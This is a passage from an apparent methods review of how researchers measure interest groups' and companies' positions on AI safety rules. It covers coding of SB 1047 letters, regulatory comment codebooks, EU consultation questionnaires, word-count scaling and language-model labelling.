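The paper recommends using the data for questions that depend on which side a group took, and naming the set of bills to which the conclusions apply. Researchers can give more weight to the kinds of bills that MapLight under-covers, or model how bills came to be included. The paper warns that studies of bill outcomes will tend to understate the effect of lobbying, because the sample has too few failed bills.

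That warning doesn't hold for every measure. Suppose industry fights 1,000 safety bills, of which 20 leave committee, and ignores another 1,000, of which 100 leave committee. The success rates are 2% and 10%, a gap of 8 points. Now suppose a dataset covers 90% of the bills that got out and 25% of those that died:

| | Bills that got out | Bills that died | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fought, all bills | 20 | 980 | 2% |
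| Ignored, all bills | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Fought, covered bills | 18 | 245 | 7% |
| Ignored, covered bills | 90 | 225 | 29% |

The gap has grown to 22 points, which makes opposition look far more powerful than it was. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, are about 5.4 times higher for ignored bills in both versions. A researcher who compares odds would therefore get the right answer, as long as coverage depends only on how far a bill got. Coverage probably depends on opposition as well, since a bill that nobody fights or endorses can't enter the dataset.

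### Left-right scores

Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020), in *Polarized Pluralism*, used a large set of positions on congressional bills to place more than 2,600 interest groups and 950 members of Congress on one left-right scale. They treated a group's position on a bill like a legislator's vote, then used a statistical model to find the arrangement of groups, legislators and bills along a line that best predicted who would support or oppose each bill. A group that usually sides with conservative members is placed near them, even if it has never mentioned ideology.

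The scores showed little conservative skew among groups overall, but a skew appeared when the researchers gave more weight to groups that spent more on lobbying and campaign contributions. The skew a study finds therefore depends on whether it counts only groups' positions or also weights them by spending.

These scores are a poor guide to views on safety rules. A group's score summarises all its positions on bills, and only about 3% of the positions in MapLight's data concern technology bills. The MapLight data that Lorenz and colleagues describe also stop in 2018, before Anthropic existed. Even an up-to-date score might not help, because AI safety bills can split people who agree on most other things. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and two of its best-known critics in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, are all Democrats.

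### Two companies under three rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, and how many of the two count as opponents depends on the codebook.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August under a subject line ending in "OPPOSE". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is a little unfair, because Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans on matters of national security. But he asked for no amendments, so the letter clearly scores 3 for strength.

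Anthropic's first letter is friendlier and much more detailed. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July under the heading "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if legislators made all its proposed changes. It did not commit to a position if they made only some. The 15 changes included dropping a planned state regulator, removing the identity checks that cloud companies would have to run on customers, and allowing 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents. Because several of the changes would remove a requirement, the letter scores a 2, the same as a letter from an opponent asking for the same cuts.

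Legislators then amended the bill. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that they had adopted many of its proposed changes but left out many others. The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain, and it did not write that it supported the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) nevertheless reported support, while a news report on ThePrint quoted the judgement about costs and benefits. Coders who rely on news stories, as MapLight's staff sometimes do, could record different positions depending on which report they read.

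Three reasonable rules give different results:

- The heading rule takes the side named at the top of the letter.
- The as-written rule asks whether the organisation would want the current version to pass.
- The objection rule counts anyone who criticises the bill's requirements or asks for them to be cut.

| Rule | Anthropic, 23 July | Anthropic, 21 August | OpenAI, 21 August | Opponents at end of July | Opponents at end of August |
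|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Support | No position | Oppose | 0 | 1 |
| As written | Oppose | Support | Oppose | 1 | 1 |
| Objection | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | 1 | 2 |

The as-written rule counts Anthropic as the only opponent in July and OpenAI as the only opponent in August. A dataset that counts every organisation that ever opposed the bill would have two opponents. The CHORUS rule records "support with amendments" as support, so it would count Anthropic's July letter as support.

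ThePrint's report also mentions letters in which Google and Meta expressed concerns. Counting both companies under the objection rule would bring the number of developers opposed to SB 1047 to four. Applying the other rules to them would require the text of the letters.

The as-written rule fits the definition of position best, because it ties each code to a version of the bill. But two careful coders could disagree about the July letter, since a company that does not support a bill is not necessarily against it. The objection rule suits research on pressure to weaken a bill. Anthropic, for example, asked for far more specific cuts in its July letter than OpenAI did in a letter headed "OPPOSE". However, the objection rule also groups a company that thinks a bill is probably worth passing with one that wants it defeated. Storing the heading, the version of the bill and the list of demands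 in separate columns is safest, because readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer.

Conditional opposition is just as hard to code. The California State Assembly's 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as opposed unless amended. The count is therefore two or five, depending on whether conditional opponents are included. Four of the five had signed the September 2024 letter against SB 1047. The other ten signers of that letter are not on the list. SB 53 was a milder bill and may have satisfied them, but some may have signed the letter without ever caring much about AI safety rules.

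## Comments on proposed rules and consultation responses

Companies can be more specific in comments to an agency than in letters to legislators, because a proposed rule gives them a draft to go through line by line. This makes their demands easier to find, but their overall position can be harder to judge, since a company may welcome a rule and then ask the agency to remove most of it.

### One comment, code by code

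*Iterative Hand-Coding and Computational Text Analysis* (Judge-Lord 2024) describes a project that collected more than 58 million comments on US federal rules. The project's *Codebook* lists what coders record about each comment.

To illustrate the codes, suppose Congress has passed the invented bill from earlier, and the agency now proposes a rule that developers must report serious incidents within three days. No reporting rule exists yet. Alder, which told Congress it opposed the bill unless the deadline was fifteen days, sends a six-page comment. Alder welcomes a national rule and makes four requests: a fifteen-day deadline, a definition of "serious incident" that covers only events in which someone was hurt, confidential treatment of reports, and an exemption for models used only internally. It ends by endorsing its trade association's comment.

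The coder first decides what the main conflict is about, which can take some interpretation. Here the conflict is over how much developers must report. The coder then compares Alder's preferred policy with the current policy and the proposed one.

| Code | Position on the proposed change | Simplified code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule moves in the wrong direction | Opposes |
| 2 | Prefers current policy | Opposes |
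| 3 | Supports the change but wants less of it | Supports |
| 4 | Supports the rule as proposed | Supports |
| 5 | Supports the change but wants more of it | Supports |
| 6 | The rule does not go far enough to accept | Opposes |
| 0 | No position of any kind | None |

Alder gets a 3, because it wants something between no rule and the proposed one. If the narrow definition and the exemption left developers with almost nothing to report, a second coder might conclude that Alder would rather have no rule and is being polite about it, and give it a 2. Coders can mark such a case as "unsure" in a separate column.

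The disagreement matters because Judge-Lord reduces the six positions to "supports" and "opposes" for some analyses. If Alder is coded 3, it counts as a supporter of a rule that it wants to cut back in four places. The "opposes" group combines companies that want no rule with groups that want a much stricter one. One real commenter called a proposal "utterly inadequate" and asked the agency to withdraw it unless it was strengthened. Such comments are rare, but safety groups could well write them about AI rules, so a study of industry opposition should keep all six codes.

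The codes also describe a commenter's position on the proposed change, not on regulation in general. Suppose a new administration proposes to abolish incident reporting and Alder supports the proposal. Its code is now 4, so a chart of opposition over time would show Alder becoming less hostile even though its views haven't changed. This may partly explain why corporate comments overwhelmingly opposed rules proposed under President Obama and were more supportive of those proposed under President Trump. To measure opposition to safety rules, researchers have to combine the position code with the codebook's separate code for the rule's direction, which runs from 1 (rolls back regulation) to 5 (increases it).

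Next, the coder copies out the sentence that best sums up what Alder wants, followed by up to three specific requests. Alder made four, so the coder must leave one out. The coder should keep the requests that matter most to the organisation, even if others come first in the comment, and two careful coders could choose differently. The limit would be a serious problem for a letter like Anthropic's on SB 1047, which proposed 15 changes. But because coders copy the commenter's own words, anyone can check a code against the sentence it is based on.

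The coder's last step is to record the coalition. Alder endorsed its association's comment, so the coder groups the two under the association's name. The coder marks this coalition as "private" because its leading members would profit from what it asks for. Organisations can share a coalition without mentioning each other if their requests are compatible. If several organisations sign one comment, it gets one row under the main organiser's name, so Cedar's letter with forty-one signatures would count once.

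Coders later compare each request with the final rule and grade how much of the request the agency granted, although a granted request does not prove that the comment caused the change.

### Which comments to read, and whether coders agreed

Nobody can read 58 million comments, and a random sample would represent industry poorly. In Judge-Lord's example, a random sample of comments on the Trump administration's Affordable Clean Energy Rule would almost certainly contain only form letters from environmentalists' campaigns and miss the single comment from the American Petroleum Institute. A researcher could then conclude that the regulated industry had not taken part, even though it was much more successful than the environmental groups in getting what it asked for.

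He therefore selects comments in several ways. A program removes phrases copied from the proposed rule, then identifies form letters by finding comments that share a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others. Coders read one example of each form letter. For two samples of rules, one random and one weighted towards rules with many comments, they also read nearly all comments from organisations or with attached files. A further check ensures that they read at least one comment from each type of organisation that took part. Because of the weighting, the results describe contentious rules better than routine ones.

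The size of the hand-coded sample is unclear. The paper's abstract gives 13,000 comments, its introduction 10,894 and its results section 6,171 documents. *Iterative Human Coding and Computational Text Analysis*, Judge-Lord's short summary of the project, also gives 10,894. A table of results by agency adds up to 6,165 documents on 45 rules, although the team had prepared spreadsheets for 200 rules. The smaller figure may cover only the coding that was ready for analysis, but the paper does not explain why the three numbers differ.

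The fifteen coders first coded the same comments, partly to measure their agreement, and then worked on separate rules. The paper reports no agreement score, so readers cannot tell how consistently the coders distinguished a 2 from a 3.

In another check, a program flagged coalitions whose members had very different codes, and the team reviewed them. One coalition consisted of organisations recorded as asking the tax authorities to exempt dog racing from a rule on internet gambling, and coders had graded one of them as much more successful than the rest. That organisation had in fact asked for an exemption for "pari-mutuel wagering", a form of pooled betting. The agency had granted this, so the team moved the organisation to a different coalition.

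This check catches real mistakes, but it can't replace independent coding. If a coder misreads every member of a coalition in the same way, the error won't stand out. Some discrepancies also remain. In the paper's table of examples, the elected official Steve Bullock and the group Issue One belong to one coalition opposing the same tax rule, yet Bullock's success is graded −2 (the worst outcome) and Issue One's 2 (the best). They may have made different requests, but then it is unclear why they were placed in the same coalition.

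Coding errors matter more here because the project applies the codes from 10,894 hand-coded comments to about 41 million others that share text with them. On average, each hand-coded comment determines the codes of about 3,800 others. This is reasonable for form letters, since identical letters make identical demands, but an error in coding a popular letter is repeated for everyone who sent it.

### Coding paragraph by paragraph

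Alder's comment received a single position code, although its opening and its requests expressed different positions. In *Measuring interest group agendas in regulatory proposals*, Workman, Carlson and colleagues (2021) coded individual paragraphs instead. They divided 493 comments on 31 proposals by the US Department of Education into 5,315 paragraphs and assigned each paragraph one of 29 topics. They reasoned that a sentence is too short to show the complexity of an argument, while a single code for a whole document loses most of its detail.

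Three undergraduate coders agreed 90% of the time when applying the final list of 29 topics. With that many topics, coders would seldom match by chance, so percent agreement is less misleading here than it can be with two categories when one is much more common than the other. A chance-corrected score would be about 0.90 if the coders used all the topics equally often, and about 0.87 if half the paragraphs were about one topic and the rest were spread evenly across the others.

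The codes record what organisations wrote about but not which side they took. A paragraph praising a reporting deadline and one attacking it would get the same code. Researchers could add a second code for whether each paragraph asks for a stricter rule, a weaker one or neither. If nine of Alder's twelve paragraphs asked for a weaker rule and one welcomed the rule, those counts would show the mismatch that a single 3 hides. Coders would probably agree less often on direction than on topic, because companies tend to make their subject clear but not how much change they want.

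Paragraph counts also give longer comments more weight. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, contributed 137 paragraphs, while the average comment had about 11. Counting each paragraph separately would give the union about twelve times the weight of an average commenter, so it is usually better to calculate shares within each organisation first.

Workman and colleagues chose only from proposals that had received between 1 and 100 comments. Hand-coding is manageable at that scale, but many of the best-known AI proceedings drew far more comments.

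### Evidence in comments on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied what commenters cite when they write to federal agencies about AI. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish their proposals, for terms such as "large language model" and "frontier model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets, across 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Some contain proposed rules, and others are requests for information, in which an agency asks for views before proposing anything.

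An agency's response shows that it took the proceeding seriously. But a study of opposition that required a response would miss important cases, because it would exclude any proposal that an agency dropped without responding after companies objected.

The 40 dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers obtained 146 of these through Freedom of Information Act requests because agencies had not published them, so a dataset rebuilt from public websites alone will be incomplete.

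The researchers then cut the collection to 2,664 comments, about 19% of the total:

- They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. Individuals had written 8,327 of these, and most of the other 2,125 were form comments.
- They removed files with little or no readable text, such as images and spreadsheets.
- They removed extra attachments, such as reports and news articles sent along with a comment.
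- They removed exact and near-duplicate comments within each docket.

The two-page limit suits Tran and colleagues' study because short comments seldom cite anything. *Policy Influence*, a chapter of Judge-Lord's dissertation, notes that almost all empirical studies of rulemaking also discard unsophisticated comments from ordinary people. But a company can reject a rule outright in one page, and a dataset of positions would need to include that comment. Tran and colleagues had no information on commenter type for the 2,125 short comments not attributed to individuals, so they can't show how many companies the limit removed. One of their statistical models also groups the final 2,664 comments into only 26 dockets, which suggests that it used no comments from 14 of the study's 40 dockets.

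Four raters marked the citations in six comments, which contained 153 passages. Kappa was 0.71 for where each passage was and 1.00 for its type, such as a link or a footnote. The perfect score is less impressive because a web link is hard to mistake for a footnote. By the usual conventions, 0.71 supports tentative conclusions, but it rests on six comments whose passages are not independent of each other. The raters then marked 101 more documents individually, and the team used these to check a language model that extracted citations from the whole collection. The model's F1 scores were between 0.81 and 0.86 for the different types of passage.

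The main finding depends on the classification of commenters, which the agreement test does not cover. A program searched the web for each organisation and assigned it a standard industry code. It was right for 84 of the 100 in a test set. Many of its mistakes may be harmless, since a company can receive the wrong industry code and still end up in the right broad group.

The main finding is that businesses cite less than most other organisations in comments of the same length. The table shows the estimates for a comment of typical length.

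| Commenter | Citations compared with business | Approximate number of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies making informal arguments and associations making legal ones. A study that combined the two as "industry" would miss this difference.

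They found no reliable difference between businesses and others in self-citation, although they had expected businesses to cite their own work more, as earlier research had found for industry comments on public health. Self-citation was common among all kinds of organisation, and 38 commenters accounted for 55% of it.

Citation counts do not measure opposition, since a company can reject a rule without citing anything and a university can cite forty articles in support of it. Tran and colleagues did not examine why a commenter cited a source, and they acknowledge that their data do not record which policy options a comment endorses. They are therefore interpreting citation counts when they describe businesses as "issue advocates", who push for one option, and civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who keep several open. A campaign group that cites every kind of source may be using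 all of them to argue for a single demand.

The count also leaves out appended reports, as well as companies' descriptions of their own test results when these have no link or footnote. The finding is still useful evidence against the idea that industry sends regulators large amounts of technical material, at least in public comments.

Tran and colleagues mention research on US tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest. Making the same comparison for AI would require coding the position of each of the 2,664 comments.

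### The 10,068 responses to the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan, and in April it published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify the full set. The model assigned each respondent to "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and gave each response up to two of six worldviews, including "Accelerationist", for those who favour speed and deregulation, and "Safety Advocate".

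The researchers checked the coding only lightly. They compared two language models, which agreed on about 99% of respondent types and about 85% of worldviews. They then chose the cheaper model and refined the instructions, so the 85% does not describe the final labels. They also corrected a few misclassifications by hand. Their description of the method includes no score comparing the labels with human coding, and two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

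The 99% agreement between the models is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The final data contain 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. Two models that each assigned 97% of responses to Civil Society at random would agree about 95% of the time. If the models disagreed on 1% of all responses, that would be about 100 cases, which is many compared with the 265 responses from technology companies.

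The categories are a bigger problem for anyone studying industry. Under the instructions, "Civil Society" includes every trade association, whichever industry it represents, as well as large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. All 14 associations that asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 would be in this category, alongside civil rights groups and thousands of private individuals. Comparisons between industry and civil society therefore leave much of organised business out of the industry side.

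The worldviews are also hard to apply consistently. The instructions list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but they also require the label "National Security Hawk" for responses that stress American leadership in international competition. A company that opposes regulation because China might get ahead fits both labels. The model could assign two, so it may often have given both, but a chart of first choices would depend on which instruction it prioritized.

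Responses that rejected AI altogether fit the six worldviews badly. The model discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of the paper's examples says that AI "has no place in the future of America", which is a clear position even if it contains no proposal. Another 463 responses received only one valid worldview. Most of them strongly opposed the direction of AI development, often because the writers saw it as theft of creative work, and none of the six worldviews describes that view well.

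Carvão and colleagues' close reading of 45 responses produced more usable information. They found, for example, that Google wanted federal law to override state laws affecting the most advanced models, while Anthropic favoured mandatory testing if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Two human coders could record both positions, with a quotation for each, and measure how often they agreed.

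### Questionnaires that need no coder

Researchers don't need to code responses if the government asks questions with fixed answers. The European Commission did this in its 2020 public consultation on a white paper that set out options for regulating AI. The consultation ran from February to June, a year before the Commission proposed the EU's AI Act. Respondents rated a list of concerns and possible requirements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"), and they could add comments in their own words. Researchers have also scored submissions to this consultation by computer.

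The Commission received 1,216 responses. Political scientists analysing the ratings excluded 460 responses that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, leaving 505. About 40% of these came from companies and business associations.

The researchers measured support for strict regulation by averaging each respondent's answers to six questions. Respondents rated the importance of mandatory requirements on the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety. A second average covered six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety.

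| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institution | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other (including trade unions and public authorities) | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less concerned than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, and these differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Technology companies and their associations scored 4.06 on regulation, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, but that difference could be due to chance.

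Respondents choose these ratings themselves, so no coder has to decide whether "we remain concerned" means opposition. Another team can recalculate the averages exactly, but different respondents may still mean different things by a 4.

The main weakness is a ceiling effect, meaning that nearly everyone chose a number close to the top of the scale. An NGO average of 4.72 means that at least 72% of the NGOs' answers were fives, since no other answer can be higher than 4. An NGO that wanted inspectors inside every AI company could not score higher than one that wanted a short list of basic safeguards, so the real gap between NGOs and businesses could be much larger than the measured 0.54 points.

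The business average of 4.18 also does not show that companies wanted strict regulation almost as much as NGOs did. Respondents rated how important the requirements were without being told what they would cost or who would enforce them. A company could rate human oversight as "very important" and mean an internal policy that it writes and checks itself, while an NGO giving the same answer could mean outside inspection.

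The written comments show some differences between respondents that the numerical answers do not. The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". One question asked about the importance of clear liability and safety rules. A company that feared strict liability could truthfully answer 5 because it wants a clear rule limiting its liability. A consumer group hoping for strict liability would also answer 5, and the data would not distinguish the two.

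A questionnaire could distinguish companies' positions by asking for specific choices, such as how many days developers should have to report an incident, or whether an outside auditor, the government or the company itself should check compliance. A company that wanted a 15-day deadline would then have to say so, and coders would not have to infer from its opening paragraph whether it supported the rule.

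## Coding by computer: text scaling and language models

Questionnaires with fixed answers spare researchers the coding, but companies put most of their demands in prose, and there is far more of it than people can read. Political scientists were using computers to estimate positions from such texts long before the current generation of AI. The early programs count words. In the last few years, many researchers have turned to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can follow written instructions much as a human coder follows a codebook.

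### Positions from word counts

Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed a way to find the winners and losers of EU lobbying. A researcher estimates each group's position from its written submission and compares that position with the final policy. Klüver tried two programs: Wordscores, which compares each text with reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows, and Wordfish, which needs no reference texts.

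Wordfish assumes that organisations on opposite sides use some words at different rates:

log of the expected word count = document effect + word effect + (word weight × position)

The document effect accounts for differences in comment length, and the word effect for differences in how common words are. The word weight is how strongly a word separates the two ends of the scale. Suppose "burden" has a weight of 1, and two comments of equal length have positions of +1 and −1. The expected count of "burden" is then about 7.4 times as high in the first comment as in the second. The program uses only the counts to find the weights and positions that fit them best.

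The program finds the main contrast in vocabulary, whether or not it concerns regulation, and the researcher decides what it means. If hospitals and AI developers comment on the same rule, the main contrast may be between medical and technical language. The scale would then sort organisations by their line of work instead of by how much regulation they want.

In Klüver's case study, the estimates from both programs correlated highly with hand coding. Bunea and Ibenskas (2015), in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, argued that EU position papers often violate the programs' assumptions. In a consultation on CO2 emissions from cars, the computer's estimates matched human coding only to a limited extent, and the two methods led to different conclusions about how successful the groups had been. Klüver (2015), in *The promises of quantitative text analysis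 in interest group research*, replied that none of these objections prevents researchers from using the method, which had made possible the largest study of its kind at the time.

*Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations* (Egerod, 2016) examined when Wordfish works. Egerod hand-coded 151 documents from three EU consultations on financial rules, marking each statement as a call for more or less regulation. Wordfish then ranked the same organisations many times, with some documents removed between runs. A correlation of 1 between the Wordfish and hand-coded rankings would mean an exact match, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

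With all documents included, the correlation was slightly negative in two consultations and about 0.45 in the third. In the best runs it reached 0.87, 0.70 and just over 0.50. Wordfish generally did best in runs with few documents, after Egerod had removed most types of organisation but kept the one that had taken part most. Results improved when documents were longer and more similar, and also when there were more of them, once Egerod controlled for length and similarity.

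These results support Bunea and Ibenskas more than Klüver, at least for studies of opposition. Without hand coding, a researcher would not know whether a given run was accurate. Wordfish is also least dependable when the documents come from very different authors, as they do in a comparison of companies with unions and consumer groups. In the venture capital consultation, it badly misplaced the European Commission, whose position is used to measure each group's success. Another error involved a Bulgarian association of asset managers, whose paper mostly described how Bulgaria applied the existing rules.

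Studies of party manifestos have found similar problems. *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration* compares several methods across eight European countries. Expert surveys, sentence-by-sentence hand coding and a checklist gave consistent results, while Wordscores and Wordfish gave poor or inconsistent ones. The checklist is a fixed set of questions that a coder answers about a document without coding every sentence. It took fewer resources than full hand coding and was just as reliable and valid, so it may be the best choice for a study of a few dozen letters. Bunea and Ibenskas (2016), in *Estimating Interest Groups’ Policy Positions through Content Analysis*, advise choosing between human and automated coding according to the topic, the research question and the documents.

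### How Kim and colleagues built 279,104 positions

Word counts barely distinguish "we oppose the audit requirement" from "we oppose weakening the audit requirement". A language model can usually tell them apart because it takes the whole sentence into account. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find positions in federal lobbying reports from 2009 to 2022, although the law does not require filers to state a position.

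1. They split the "specific issues" field of every report into lines and kept the lines that named a House or Senate bill. This gave about 1.4 million pairs of a bill and a line.
2. They kept only lines containing one of 25 keywords, such as "endorse", "defeat", "amend" and "watch".
3. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, each line with the bill's number and titles. The model had to answer with one of five labels: support, oppose, amend, monitor or mention. "Mention" was for lines without a clear position. One line that began with the word "defeat" and two bill numbers became "oppose".
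4. For organisations whose text gave no clear position, they used a graph neural network, a program that learns from the links between things. The links here connected interest groups, bills, lobbyists and legislators.

The network step assumes that groups that lobby in similar ways, through similar contacts, will take similar positions. Kim and colleagues trained the network on GPT-4's labels and on 22,635 positions that MapLight's staff had collected by hand. They kept a predicted label only when the network gave it a probability above 0.9.

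| Position | All | Inferred by the network | Labelled from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend or monitor | 188,639 | 137,023 | 51,616 |
| Support | 79,303 | 54,204 | 25,099 |
| Oppose | 11,162 | 5,456 | 5,706 |
| Total | 279,104 | 196,683 | 82,421 |

About 70% of the positions are therefore inferred from an organisation's connections rather than taken from a written record. The dataset covers 12,032 groups and 42,475 bills, far more than the part of MapLight's data that can be matched to lobbying reports.

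The network predicted "amend" poorly, so Kim and colleagues merged it with "monitor". This is a serious loss for research on safety rules, because a company trying to delete an audit requirement gets the same label as one that is only monitoring the bill.

Inference from connections is also least trustworthy when an industry is divided. An entry like Anthropic's on the AI OVERWATCH Act ("matters related to export controls and model distillation") contains none of the 25 keywords, so the network would have to infer the position from connections. Anthropic and its trade association took opposite sides on three chip-export bills in 2026, but a network that relies on similar industries, bills and contacts could easily put them on the same side.

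Opposition to a bill isn't always opposition to regulation. Kim and colleagues report that 28% of positions on environmental protection bills were opposed, compared with 4% on tax bills. The environmental figure includes both companies fighting stricter rules and campaign groups fighting deregulation, as they did with the Stop the War on Coal Act of 2012. Separating them would require coding each bill's direction, as Judge-Lord's coders do for agency rules.

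### What the accuracy checks cover

To check GPT-4's labels, two of the researchers independently coded a set of lines. They kept the 391 lines they agreed on, and GPT-4 matched their labels on about 97% of these. But lines on which two people agree are mostly the easy ones. For example, if the two had coded 500 lines and disagreed on 109, and GPT-4 was right on 97% of the agreed lines and 60% of the disputed ones, its accuracy across all 500 would be about 89%. The paper does not report how many lines were discarded, so readers can't make this correction.

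The sample also contained only lines that the two coders thought expressed a position, so it can't measure how often GPT-4 found support or opposition in a line that merely mentioned a bill. Kim and colleagues tried several prompts, the instructions given to the model, and chose the simplest, which lists the five labels without defining them. If they compared the prompts on the same 391 lines, that also makes the reported accuracy slightly too high, because the chosen prompt may have suited those particular lines.

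A second check compared GPT-4's labels with MapLight's. They agreed on 1,076 (91%) of the 1,182 pairs of a group and a bill that appear in both datasets. This is better evidence, because MapLight's staff worked from different documents, but it covers only "support" and "oppose", and about four in five positions in each source are "support". If the shared pairs had the same balance, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.72, which is high enough for tentative conclusions.

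Kim and colleagues report F1 scores for the network. An F1 score combines precision, the share of positions labelled "oppose" that really are opposed, and recall, the share of opposed positions that the network finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The network's F1 score was 79 out of 100 for "support", 81 for "amend or monitor" and only 64 for "oppose". An F1 of 64 would result, for example, if the test data contained 100 opposing positions and the network labelled 100 positions "oppose", 64 of them correctly. Precision and recall would both be 64%, and the network would miss 36 opposing positions and wrongly label 36 others "oppose". The positions counted as correct in this test are labels from GPT-4 and MapLight, so any errors in those sources affect these scores.

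The published labels are probably more accurate than these scores suggest, because Kim and colleagues dropped predictions with a probability of 0.9 or less. But this filter may remove opponents more often than others, since the network predicts them less well. Only 2.8% of the network's published positions are "oppose", compared with 6.9% of the positions taken from the text. This gap could also arise because groups that write vague reports oppose bills less often, and the data can't separate the two explanations. For counting industry opponents, it is probably better to use only the positions from the text, and then read the lines that GPT-4 marked "oppose".

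### Stable scores that don't match the questionnaire

A language model can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested this on the European Commission's consultation about AI rules, in which many organisations filled in a questionnaire and wrote a text.

They collected 857 submissions from February 2020 to April 2021, of which 348 included both free text and the questionnaire answers they needed. They asked Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score each text from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability (being able to explain how an AI system reaches its results). They ran the procedure five times, compared the runs, and then compared the scores with the same organisations' questionnaire answers.

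| Score | Agreement across the five runs | Correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.18 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.10 |

The first column is an intraclass correlation, an agreement score for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect. The runs gave almost identical scores, but those scores barely predicted organisations' answers. The best of them, for rights, accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers. It correlated nearly as strongly with answers about explainability (0.16) as with answers about rights (0.18). The scores may reflect a general readiness to discuss risks instead of three separate concerns.

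The mismatch varied systematically with the type of respondent. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put both sets of scores on a common scale, relative to the average of the 348 respondents, and subtracted the questionnaire score from the text score. The gap was +1.00 for the 38 business associations, or roughly one standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.33), and −0.70 for the 15 public authorities. NGOs (−0.15) and academics (−0.20) were close to zero.

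A gap of +1.00 means that business associations scored much higher, relative to other respondents, in their texts than in their questionnaire answers. Low questionnaire answers could also produce this gap, and businesses did report less concern than other groups in the questionnaire, so the gap does not show that associations wrote about risks more than anyone else. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that associations may stress risks in public to look responsible to regulators and investors, but they acknowledge that their design can't show intent. Professional associations may just write more thorough submissions that touch on every topic the Commission raised.

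Other results matter less for measuring opposition. Neighbouring countries tended to have similar gaps, though the differences between European regions were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Respondents who rated safety risks as important also gave more support to explainability, whatever the size of their gap. This result comes only from questionnaire answers, so it can't validate the text scores.

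The low correlations may not mean that the model misread the texts, because the prompt and the questionnaire measured different things. The model judged whether a text talked about safety risks, accidents or reliability, while respondents reported how much the risk mattered to them. An organisation can be very worried about safety and still write four pages about liability. A careful human following the same prompt might have given the same scores as the model.

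Batzdorfer and Santagiustina accept much of this, and they tried a second prompt that asked the model to predict the questionnaire answers, with examples and a description of each point on the scale. The correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16. However, the new prompt also told the model to give a zero when a text did not mention the subject, which weakens the test. Nearly all respondents had chosen high numbers, which limits how well any score could correlate with their answers. The study also didn't have people code the same texts, so it can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the model and how much from the difference between a public submission and a questionnaire.

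The objection therefore weakens any claim that the model read badly, but it supports the main argument. Agreement across the five runs was 0.995, so a study that reported only that figure would have looked excellent even though the prompt and the questionnaire measured different things.

The risk is even greater in research on industry opposition, because a group can be concerned about AI without supporting new rules. A trade association might write that AI can cause serious accidents but that existing product law already deals with them. Its text would score high on safety concern even though the association opposes the new rule.

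### How the choice of model and prompt changes findings

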